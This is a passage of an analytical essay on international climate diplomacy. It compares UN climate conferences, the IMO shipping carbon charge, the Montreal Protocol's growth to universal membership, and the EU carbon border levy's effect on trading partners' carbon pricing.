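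Members then began to leave, much as Barrett's model would predict for a treaty with no serious penalty. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, and Japan and Russia refused targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment creating that period took legal effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. Negotiating with too many countries can hardly explain all this. The Senate complained that too few countries were bound, and a group of ten that included China and India would have faced the same complaint.

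The Copenhagen conference came closer to Naím's method, six months after he published it. Two years of talks on a successor to Kyoto had produced no text that the full conference could adopt. On the last scheduled day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main points of a short accord among themselves. Several governments, including those of Venezuela, Bolivia and Sudan, objected to the contents and to their exclusion from the drafting. The conference took note of the accord rather than adopting it, so the accord had no formal standing.

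At Copenhagen, five leaders reached a deal in a day, though they settled for voluntary pledges. The accord had more influence than its reception suggested. The Cancún package, adopted over Bolivia's protest, took up its main elements: a 2°C limit on warming, national pledges, and a promise of $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. Just Security's *W(h)ither Climate "Multilateralism"?* (2026) credits Copenhagen with laying the groundwork for Paris. This is good evidence that a small group can break a deadlock, but the group needed the UN conference to turn its text into an agreement other countries accepted.

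The Paris Agreement made pledges the general rule. Every party must submit a target every five years, each more ambitious than the last, but it chooses the target itself and is not legally bound to meet it. The negotiations took about seven years, according to Just Security. Governments ratify quickly when they have written their own obligations, and the agreement came into force in less than eleven months, compared with more than seven years for the Kyoto Protocol.

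### Belém and Antalya

Before COP30 opened, governments proposed a record eight extra agenda items, including rich countries' duty to provide finance and trade restrictions adopted in the name of climate policy. The final decision mentioned neither a fossil fuel phase-out nor an end to deforestation, although many delegations wanted both. It did include a goal to triple finance for adapting to climate change, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). Brazil, which held the presidency, promised to write voluntary roadmaps on fossil fuels and deforestation under its own authority. Groups of willing countries, including a new coalition on carbon markets, also worked alongside the formal talks.

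A year later in Antalya, Turkey, the talks ran two days over and still produced no overall political agreement. It was the first time since Copenhagen that a COP had failed to get a deal adopted by all, according to *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026). This time the governments that refused were mainly those wanting stronger action. The European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or raising climate finance, according to *COP31* (Carbon Brief, 2026). *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026) records objections from the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, Belize and Panama. Panama had warned that it would oppose any decision that did not open the way to majority voting.

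Accounts of who caused the collapse differ. *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who led the negotiations, said Saudi Arabia had insisted on removing the words "fossil fuels" while the EU and others insisted on keeping them. Sources in the presidency told Hürriyet Daily News, in *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference based on earlier decisions and that the EU then objected to the trade provisions. Both accounts may be partly right, since the final draft recalled the 2023 Dubai agreement, which calls for a transition away from fossil fuels, but did not repeat those words.

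Majority voting might not have been enough to adopt the fossil fuel language. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, cite unnamed sources who say the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, almost exactly two-thirds of the parties, for a fossil fuel roadmap. But they also list negotiating groups that did not support it, with a combined membership of more than 100 developing countries. The two numbers cannot both be right. Chatterjee and Kung were writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU's position, and members of a bloc do not always agree with its spokesman. Still, if even 70 countries had voted against the roadmap, it would have failed under a two-thirds rule. Vanuatu's climate minister blamed a "small group of states" for blocking progress, but the opposition may have been much larger.

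Countries did agree on 36 agenda items in Antalya, including the rules of the Adaptation Fund and further guidance on carbon markets. They could not agree on the work programme for cutting emissions, and they postponed the item on decision-making. On 3 December Simon Stiell, head of the UN climate secretariat, announced reforms that would give the secretariat a larger role in advising each presidency and keep diplomacy going through the year. The plan keeps decision-making by consensus, according to The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026).

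### Reports, money and a seat for small states

Much of what the UN process provides is routine, such as the reports on emissions and progress that countries submit in a common format every two years under the Paris Agreement. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026. A coalition with a common carbon price would need such figures to check its own members and compare them with outsiders. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had also submitted new national plans, according to the UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), an early version of the agreement that failed in Antalya.

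Poorer countries also receive money through the UN climate system, though slowly. At Copenhagen, rich countries promised $100 billion a year by 2020. They first passed that amount in 2022 and exceeded it by a growing margin in 2023 and 2024. COP29 in Baku set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035. A separate fund pays for loss and damage, meaning harm that countries can no longer prevent or adapt to. By COP31 it had received 176 requests from 119 developing countries, for about $2.8 billion in total. Almost none of those countries would belong to a group of ten large economies, and a group of likely donors probably would not have created the fund if those countries had not taken part in the negotiations.

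The argument from legitimacy concerns both representation and compliance. Just Security's essay points out that a decision accepted by almost every government sends a strong signal even when the text is weak, and that governments may be less willing to carry out a decision they voted against. It also warns that giving up on the COPs could free important states from pressure to act, because some of the largest economies have been the most reluctant to join coalitions outside them. That reluctance is a problem for a proposal that depends on large economies volunteering.

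The Paris Agreement's effect on national policy is harder to establish. Before the agreement, some projections put eventual warming above 4°C, and the draft text from Antalya puts it at about 2.6°C if countries carry out their plans in full. But the negotiators were assessing their own work, and the comparison uses one of the higher earlier forecasts and assumes that countries keep all their promises. Solar power and batteries would also have become cheaper to some extent without any treaty. Annual emissions have grown by 40% since the early 1990s.

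Still, the five-year cycle gives ministries a deadline, and some governments watch what others promise, as Singapore's does when it sets its carbon tax. Small coalitions also hope to use this kind of peer pressure, but the UN process applies it to almost every country at once. It probably accounts for some of the improvement, though temperature projections can't show how much.

### A carbon charge that countries could vote on

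The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can decide by vote, so it offers a rough test of whether the consensus rule causes the trouble with universal talks. Shipping produces around 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2023 IMO members agreed to aim for net zero by or around 2050. Their main instrument was to be the Net-Zero Framework, a fuel standard combined with a carbon charge on ships above 5,000 gross tonnes.

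The framework sets two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship may emit per unit of energy. In 2028, the looser limit would be 4% below the 2008 average and the stricter one 17% below it. A ship that exceeded the stricter limit would have to buy "remedial units", at $100 per tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 per tonne above the looser one. A ship whose fuel still matched the 2008 average would pay $380 per tonne on 4% of its emissions and $100 per tonne on another 13%, or about $28 for each tonne it emitted. Under the limits planned for 2030, 8% and 21% below the average, it would pay about $43. A ship that stayed below the stricter limit would earn credits it could sell. The charges would go into a fund for cleaner shipping, which would also help developing countries.

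The charge is thus much lighter than the $380 figure suggests, and it starts near the bottom of the range the IMF economists proposed for large emitters. However, it would apply to ships registered in nearly every country.

In April 2025, the IMO's environment committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The majority was 80% of the votes cast, well above the two-thirds that formal adoption would require. Oil producers led the opposition. Several Pacific island states abstained because they had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions. The United States had walked out of the talks and threatened to retaliate for any fees on American ships.

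The session to adopt the framework met in October. A week before the vote, three US cabinet secretaries announced that the US was considering measures against countries that supported the framework, including extra port fees, a ban on their ships entering American ports, visa restrictions for crews, and sanctions on officials. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, both with large merchant fleets, broke with the rest of the EU and abstained.

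The American threats very likely changed some votes, since the coalition had looked secure six months earlier and the text had barely changed, but the vote counts alone cannot show how many. Adjourning also allowed governments that had doubts about the cost or had not seen the detailed rules to avoid voting against a climate measure.

For a time the framework seemed likely to survive. The talks that resumed a few months later were "quite constructive", according to Just Security's essay. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the text came through another round in September 2026 largely intact, despite a push by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it. A working group in November went worse, with several delegations arguing that mandatory payments fell outside the pollution treaty the IMO was amending, according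 to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

When the committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it spent the day reserved for the adoption vote negotiating, and approved an outline for a new text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the changes. A single limit would replace the two at first and split later, on a date the outline leaves open. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in clean shipping projects and keeping the returns, instead of paying into the common fund. A group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this option.

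The new rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030. Talks on the new text resume in April 2027. At the end of 2026, the carbon charge for shipping had been approved but not adopted, and its weaker replacement still had no numbers.

The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the issue could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification, according to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. His concern is reasonable because national authorities must inspect ships and enforce the rules. But the decision also means that the IMO still had to seek consensus, even though it had the right to vote. Most countries still backed the framework's core design, including the two limits and the fund,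 according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but they were unwilling or unable to use their majority.

### Too many countries, or one strong opponent?

The large number of participants clearly caused some of the problems at the COPs. In Belém the president missed delegates who were trying to object and declared decisions adopted, then apologised. In Antalya some groups of developing countries went days without a consultation or a new text. Because the talks covered so many issues, governments also withheld concessions on one to gain on another. At COP30, for example, the EU offered to move on adaptation finance only if the conference delivered on emissions. Ten governments negotiating only a carbon price would avoid most of these problems, but if they came from the G20, which includes both the EU and Saudi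 Arabia, they would still disagree over fossil fuels.

A voting rule would have dealt with the veto that oil producers secured in 1991, however many countries were negotiating. Neither a voting rule nor a smaller group of countries would have brought the United States into the Kyoto Protocol, because the obstacle was in the Senate.

The shipping case is the most troubling one for advocates of both approaches. More than 100 countries took part and agreed on a carbon charge, so the number of participants did not prevent a deal. The United States then set out to break it. A coalition of ten economies could have excluded the United States from the negotiations, but port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions work just as well against the members of a small coalition. Large economies can retaliate in ways that a small island state cannot, but they also have more trade with the United States to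 lose, and Feldstein's point that coercion works best on partners applies to them.

A smaller group can put pressure on the shipping industry by charging for emissions at its own ports. Since 2024, the EU has charged ships that call at its ports for part of their emissions, whatever flag they fly. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, wants a single global measure to replace such regional charges so that ships do not pay twice, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). If more large ports adopted their own charges, shipowners would have a stronger reason to press their governments for a global one.

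## The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the usual example of a small agreement that became universal. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed it on the first day, 16 September 1987. Timor-Leste joined exactly 22 years later, and the protocol and its parent convention became the first UN treaties to achieve universal ratification, according to the United Nations' *Treaties and Decisions*.

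The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments adopted a convention in Vienna in March 1985, but it set no limits on the chemicals. British scientists then reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two and a half years after the Vienna convention, negotiators agreed on a protocol that would halve CFC use in rich countries from 1998. Global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals have since fallen by over 95%, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008).

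### Who joined and when

The main bargain was between the United States, which wanted a 95% cut, and the European Community, which wanted a freeze, partly because Britain was worried about its chemical company ICI. They compromised on a 50% cut. By the time signing closed in September 1988, 45 states and the Community had signed. They included the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan, most of Western Europe and developing countries such as Mexico and Egypt, but not China or India.

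The treaty could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven governments that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the original text reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). It took effect on 1 January 1989, when 29 states and the Community had ratified it.

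Those 29 states therefore accounted for at least two-thirds of consumption, and probably much more. Developed countries used 88% of all CFCs at the time, according to Pfluger's *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2010). The threshold did not measure production, but the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* reports that all the major producers were among the original signatories. China and India were smaller producers, with twelve and four CFC factories respectively in 1989.

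The table counts new parties by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, which omits East Germany. There are 198 parties today, not 200, because Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia joined and later broke up.

| Year | New parties | Running total | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 30 | 30 | The United States, Japan and the Soviet Union ratify |
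| 1989 | 22 | 52 | The treaty takes effect |
| 1990 | 14 | 66 | Ban on CFC imports from outsiders due; parties agree on a fund for poor countries |
| 1991 | 9 | 75 | China joins |
| 1992 | 23 | 98 | India joins |
| 1993 | 34 | 132 | Limits on exports to outsiders begin |
| 1994–2019 | 68 | 200 | Ratification becomes universal in 2009 |

### Trade bans, delays and a fund

The treaty restricted trade with non-members in stages. By January 1990, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. From January 1993, developing-country members could not export the chemicals to non-members. Rich members still could, but these exports counted against their own consumption allowance. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from non-members a year after the list took effect. They also had to consider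 restricting goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a CFC solvent. According to Barrett, experts judged this impracticable and members never adopted it.

Brack, in a chapter on the protocol's trade rules, notes that a country could avoid these restrictions without joining if it supplied data and the members agreed that it was meeting the treaty's limits. The penalty therefore fell only on non-members that kept using the chemicals.

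Developing countries also had more time to cut their CFC use. Rich members had to freeze theirs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay each step by ten years, and in the meantime its use could grow to that limit. For China, with 1.1 billion people, the limit came to 330,000 tonnes a year, over a third of the world's annual production in the early 1970s. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could add as much as the world's entire 1986 production, even if all four obeyed the rules. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theory paper, calls the ten-year delay a cause of instability in the agreement. The delay lowered the cost of joining for poor countries, but it also reduced the benefit that other countries got from their membership.

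In London in June 1990, the members responded by setting up the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. They also agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000. The fund would have up to $240 million for its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion.

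### What China and India asked for

The United States tried to recruit China and India before there was a fund. In January 1988, Washington sent its embassies in Beijing and New Delhi a list of arguments (U.S. Department of State, *Montreal Protocol on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, 1988). The diplomats could say that the danger was real, that substitutes existed or were on the way, and that developing countries had a ten-year delay. They could also warn that members would ban imports from outsiders and that neither country should want a reputation as a "pollution haven". The list included no offer of money, and neither country signed.

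China and India wanted the industrialised countries to pay all the extra costs of giving up CFCs. In 1989 China's environment commissioner proposed an international fund and asked for substitutes "free of charge". India cared more about technology. Its officials feared that Indian firms would depend on replacement chemicals that only Western companies could make, and they wanted the right to manufacture them. Western companies did not want to give up their patents.

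The London meeting gave both countries enough to change their positions. China announced its intention to join, and the next day India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would recommend joining. In August she told parliament that India had no objection to the final compromise, according to the record of the upper house, the Rajya Sabha (1990). China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, although Pfluger treats the earlier announcements as signatures. At their June 1991 meeting, the members welcomed China's decision and increased the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament.

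The rich countries kept only part of the bargain. By the end of 1992, France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their payments, according to the India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. In *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, the Indian organisation Development Alternatives complained that the promised technology transfer had largely not happened and that small Indian firms could not get money from the fund. In China, though, the fund covered most of the cost of switching away from ozone-depleting substances.

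### Why the others followed

If scientific evidence was decisive, countries should have joined soon after the main discoveries, which were the ozone hole in 1985 and the confirmation in March 1988 that CFCs had caused it. The United States largely fits this pattern. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had taken part, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion. These numbers are very uncertain, but the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the costs had been many times higher.

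China was an exception. It was poor and expected to pay for the solution, so evidence of danger was not enough to persuade it. Before it joined the protocol, an official at its environment agency said that the Chinese would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but that the country would keep making CFCs because the call for modernisation was "so irresistible".

Another explanation is that substitutes were already cheap. If so, countries with advanced chemical industries should have joined first, and the rest gradually as prices fell. Sunstein says American industry changed its position in 1986, apparently because companies had made progress on safe substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, had already removed CFCs from its spray products to protect its public image. Barrett adds that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so they gained a new market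 when the treaty closed the old one.

But most of the inventing came later. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compares the number of American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 potential substitutes with the number on similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Patents on the substitutes were few and not increasing before 1987. The treaty then raised patents by about 400% and articles by 500%, or by 135% and 180% under a more cautious method. Patents rose gradually rather than all at once, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions until the treaty made them valuable. Some early cuts were easy, such as recycling CFCs or replacing aerosols with pump sprays, but for refrigeration and air conditioning, cheap substitutes seem to have been more a result of the treaty than a cause of it.

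Payments do not appear to have been decisive for most developing countries, which would otherwise have held out until the London meeting and then joined quickly. China and India did hold out, and Pfluger concludes that money and technology were the main reasons they joined. But Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988, and Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda followed within the year. Brazil joined three months before the fund existed. Twenty-eight governments joined in the 18 months before the London meeting and only 17 in the 18 months after, although ratification can take a long time and some of those that joined in 1992 and 1993 may have been responding to the fund.

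Trade restrictions explain the later dates better. If they mattered most, countries should have joined just before the deadlines of January 1990 and January 1993. Thirteen governments joined in the second half of 1989 and six in the first half of 1990, so there was a small rush before the first deadline. The second rush was larger and continued past the deadline, with 40 joining between July 1992 and June 1993. A few of these were newly independent states that could not have joined much earlier. Many others were small countries, such as Barbados, Samoa and Seychelles, that probably imported their CFCs and would have struggled to find a supplier.

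Barrett considers the trade restrictions the main incentive and says members never had to impose them because the threat was enough. This is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which required members to ban CFC imports from non-members starting two and a half years before India joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports his explanation that India joined because its potential export market was already shrinking and the fund offered to pay for the change. India may have needed both the the pressure of a shrinking market and the funding to join.

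Statistical studies disagree about the role of trade. *Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) found little evidence that a country's largest trading partners influenced its decision to ratify. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) considered when countries ratified as well as whether they did, and Dugoua cites it as evidence that the trade measures brought about nearly universal membership. The two results may be compatible, because the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe had joined by 1989. Most outsiders therefore already had a major trading partner inside, so differences between their partners could not explain much about which of them ratified.

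Economists also disagree about whether the treaty changed what the first movers did. Sandler and Murdoch, in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that the CFC cuts of the late 1980s were consistent with each country pursuing its own interest. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had an effect. Self-interest could well explain the modest early cuts but is a weaker explanation for the complete phase-out, which depended on substitutes that companies developed after 1987.

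### A small group inside an open treaty

The Climate Leadership Council, which advocates carbon pricing, cites the protocol as evidence that governments can start with a few key partners and expand. The treaty's threshold for entry into force supports this reading, because eleven governments could have met it if together they used enough of the chemicals. That threshold is close to Naím's idea of choosing the fewest countries that can solve a problem.

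But the founders did not choose who could join. The UN's environment programme ran the negotiations, any state could sign, and eight developing countries did so on the first day. Naím wanted latecomers to accept the original group's rules, whereas in London the members rewrote their rules to attract China and India. A closed group probably could not have made the trade bans acceptable to so many outsiders without giving them a similar chance to change the terms.

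The treaty also prevented a single holdout, or a few small users of CFCs, from blocking tighter limits. If the members could not reach consensus, two-thirds of them could adopt the change by vote, as long as that majority represented at least half of the members' total consumption. The decision would bind every member, normally after six months. The largest consumers could still block a change if they voted together.

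A smaller coalition formed within this system too. In London, 13 countries, including West Germany, Canada and Australia, promised to phase out CFCs by 1997, three years ahead of the agreed date. A year later the parties asked their expert panels to study a 1997 phase-out for all, and in 1992 they brought the deadlines forward. The 13 countries may have influenced the rest, but scientific evidence also pointed to worsening ozone loss, and that alone could have persuaded them.

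### Which conditions hold for carbon

| Condition that helped with ozone | Does it hold for carbon? |
|---|---|
| A few economies cause most of the problem | Largely |
| A few companies make the harmful product and can profit from its replacement | No; fossil fuel producers are numerous, and few lead in solar panels or batteries |
| Deep cuts pay for a large country even if it acts alone | Much less clearly, although cleaner air can justify a modest carbon price |
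| Every country suffers from the problem | Only partly; gradual warming may benefit some countries |
| Customs officers can identify the harmful goods | Yes for fuels, but not for emissions from making steel or cement |
| Rich countries can cheaply pay poor countries' costs | No; the sums are far larger |
| Binding limits encourage companies to invent substitutes | Probably |

The American share of the ozone fund was at most $60 million over three years, while the Environmental Protection Agency's figures imply that other countries' participation was worth $2,202 billion to the United States. No government has seen a climate treaty as such a bargain. Sunstein argues that American officials expected the Kyoto Protocol to cost their country a great deal and benefit it little. He wrote before solar power and batteries became cheap, so his contrast between the two treaties is now weaker for electricity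 and cars than for cement or aviation.

The Montreal Protocol is Barrett's model for the separate treaties he proposed on industrial greenhouse gases. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and he cites a 2007 study that found the protocol had already cut greenhouse emissions four times as much as Kyoto aimed to.

The trade rules are harder to copy for carbon pricing. Unlike the CFCs in a refrigerator, the carbon dioxide released in making a steel beam is not in the product itself. To charge for that carbon at the border, a government has to work out how a foreign factory made the beam, the same kind of calculation that Montreal's experts considered impracticable.

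## The EU carbon border levy and the spread of carbon pricing

The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) charges importers for the carbon dioxide that foreign factories release in making steel, cement and a few other goods. Importers only had to report these emissions from 2023 to 2025, but they have owed money for them since 1 January 2026.

The levy is the closest real counterpart to the clubs that Nordhaus and others modelled. Twenty-seven countries with a common carbon price impose a cost on outsiders without needing their consent. The process was not especially quick, though. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the plan in 2019, the law followed in May 2023, and the first payments are due on 30 September 2027.

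Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, the levy rises with the carbon released in making each product, so a clean steel mill pays little even if its country has no carbon price. A government can therefore keep its climate policy unchanged and let its exporters send their cleanest products to Europe.

### How importers pay

The levy covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. These goods made up about 3.5% of EU imports in 2024, and two-thirds of that was iron and steel, according to *The State of Border Carbon Adjustments 2026* (Triplicane, Cosbey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, a think tank.

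An importer first needs to know how much carbon dioxide the factory emitted per tonne of product. For cement and fertilisers, this includes emissions from generating the electricity the factory used. An accredited verifier has to confirm the figure. Without a verified figure, the importer must use a default value for the product and country. For most goods, the EU adds 10% to that value in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028, which raises the levy the importer pays.

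The importer then buys one certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates* explains that the price follows the average at auctions in the EU's permit market, so foreign and European producers face the same cost. The price was €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026 and €75.28 for the second, according to EUROMETAL's *European Commission announces Q2 2026 CBAM certificate price*. Certificates for 2026 go on sale in February 2027. An importer who hands in too few by the September deadline faces a penalty of €100 a tonne, according to Mondaq's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) first release of CBAM certificate price*.

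Two deductions reduce what importers pay. The first matches the free permits that European steelmakers still receive, which have long protected them from competitors with lower carbon costs. The EU created the levy to replace that protection (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*), so the deduction shrinks to zero by 2034 as the free permits disappear. The charge is therefore much lower in its first years than the certificate price suggests. The second deduction is for any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

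On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to extend the carbon border levy to another 417 products made largely of steel or aluminium from January 2028. The extension is meant to stop manufacturers from avoiding the levy by turning steel into simple parts before shipping it to Europe. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). The governments and parliament still have to adopt the deal formally.

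### Why a government might charge its own steelmakers

Suppose a foreign mill emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, and the carbon price is €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the EU and €10 in the mill's own country. Without the temporary discount for free permits, the EU charge on a tonne of imported steel is €150. The mill has already paid €20 at home, so the importer owes the EU €130.

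| Carbon price in the mill's country | Its government collects | The EU collects |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €150 |
| €10 | €20 | €130 |
| €40 | €80 | €70 |
| €75 | €150 | €0 |
| €75, with 90% of permits free | €15 | €135 |

The total is €150 in every row, so a higher carbon price at home doesn't raise the overall cost on steel bound for Europe. It also lets the government keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. This incentive is unusual in this field because it works even on a government that doesn't care about the climate.

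The last row shows why having a carbon price in law is not enough to reduce the levy. The EU deducts only what a producer has "effectively paid", after free permits, rebates and other compensation. *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026) notes that Brazil, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Vietnam all have, or are introducing, carbon prices well below the EU's, and that firms' average costs in such systems can be close to zero once free permits are counted.

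The incentive is also much weaker than it appears in the table, because other countries sell most of their steel outside the EU. Fischer and Mehling cite an estimate that exports to the EU commonly account for only 1% to 6% of other countries' output. If mills in this example export 5% of their steel to the EU, raising the carbon price from €10 to €75 lets their government capture €650 on every 100 tonnes they produce. But the mills must pay another €12,350 on the 95 tonnes they sell elsewhere. The government collects that money too, and could return some of it, but it would first have to overcome the steel industry's opposition.

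Under draft rules that the Commission published in May 2026, the EU would not recognise a carbon price charged only on exports to Europe, because the price would have to bind every operator in the sector without discrimination. However, the draft assesses payments factory by factory. Fischer and Mehling suggest that a government could set a high price for everyone, then give free permits to factories that serve the home market but not to exporters. They argue that this would keep revenue in poorer countries while preserving the incentive to adopt carbon pricing. Each factory would still save the full carbon price for each tonne of emissions it cut, at least if cutting emissions did not reduce its free permits. The average cost of making steel for the home market would hardly change.

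### What trading partners did

China supplied 17% of the EU's covered imports in 2024, Türkiye 11%, the United Kingdom 8% and India 6%. Some smaller suppliers depend more on these sales, however. The sales made up 27% of Montenegro's exports, mostly electricity, and 9% of Mozambique's, almost all from one aluminium smelter, compared with only 4% of Türkiye's.

Many governments have adopted or expanded carbon pricing since the EU announced the levy. Most had begun preparing earlier.

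| Country | What the government did | What existed before the 2019 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | Passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a permit market | Rules on reporting industrial emissions |
| India | Launched a carbon trading scheme in 2026, under a 2022 law | A market in energy-saving certificates |
| Brazil | Passed a carbon market law in December 2024 | A 2009 climate law that foresaw such a market |
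| China | Extended its permit market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025 | Local trial markets and a plan for a national one |
| Japan | Made permit trading compulsory for large emitters in 2026 | A small national carbon tax |
| Indonesia | Opened a permit market for coal power stations in 2023 | A 2017 regulation that provided for emissions trading |
| United Kingdom | Passed a law in March 2026 for its own border levy from 2027 | A carbon price, through the EU's permit market |

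The levy can hardly explain Indonesia's carbon market, since Indonesian coal power stations sell no electricity to Europe. China had planned its national market before 2019. The levy could have influenced China's later decision to add steel, cement and aluminium, which are on the EU's list. But they are also among the largest industrial emitters, so China might well have chosen them anyway. Japan's government presented its scheme as part of a strategy for growth and cleaner industry.

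Türkiye is a more plausible case. It sends 42% of its exports to the EU, and its climate law allows it to create its own border levy if needed to keep its industry competitive. Timothé Beaufils of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) names Türkiye and Brazil as countries already responding to the levy, in PIK's *How the EU's carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026). Even in Türkiye, the levy probably sped up an existing plan. Fischer and Mehling argue that it has turned some domestic industries from opponents of carbon pricing into supporters, which would matter most where officials had already drafted a scheme but could not overcome industry opposition.

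Serbia, a smaller economy, matched the EU's timing most closely. Its taxes on greenhouse gas emissions and carbon-intensive imports both took effect on 1 January 2026, the day the EU levy's paying phase began. They cover the same industries as the EU levy, except that the import tax leaves out electricity. However, Serbia is also a candidate for EU membership, and candidates must eventually align their laws with the EU's.

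Fischer and Mehling report that several major emitters have named the levy as a main reason for their carbon pricing. These statements are useful but inconclusive evidence, because governments can defend an unpopular charge more easily at home by blaming the EU.

Britain already had a carbon price, so its main concern was its trade with the EU. In May 2025 the two sides agreed to work towards linking their permit markets, which could exempt each side's goods from the other's levy. Triplicane and colleagues doubted that Britain and the EU could finish before the British levy starts in January 2027. In *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, Silva (2026) quotes an adviser at the consultancy EY who warned that differences between the two levies could delay the exemptions even after a deal on linking.

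Canada, by contrast, has scaled back carbon pricing. Its government began consulting on a border levy in 2021 but never followed up. It abolished its federal charge on fuels in April 2025 and substantially weakened its carbon price for industry in May 2026. Canada supplies under 2% of the imports covered by the EU's levy and sells most of its exports to the United States, which has no national carbon price.

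### Objections and concessions

India and South Africa have repeatedly criticized the levy as unilateral, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). They object that the EU applies its own carbon price to poorer countries that never agreed to it. The Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own climate policies, and developing countries have long insisted that rich countries should do more. The dispute reached COP30 in Belém, where some governments called for talks on such trade restrictions.

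Triplicane and colleagues counted 830 official statements or proposals about border levies at the World Trade Organization between October 2020 and December 2025. India, Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia mostly objected, while China and South Korea combined objections with calls for cooperation. In May 2025 Russia requested consultations, the first step in a formal WTO dispute, over the levy and parts of the EU's permit market. Russia had gone no further by July 2026, so it is still unclear whether the levy is lawful.

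India continued to object but also negotiated. The EU–India trade agreement, concluded in January 2026, is the first to include an annex on the levy. It provides for technical cooperation and commits the EU to try to find money for cleaner Indian industry. It also entitles India to any flexibility that the EU grants another country in applying the levy.

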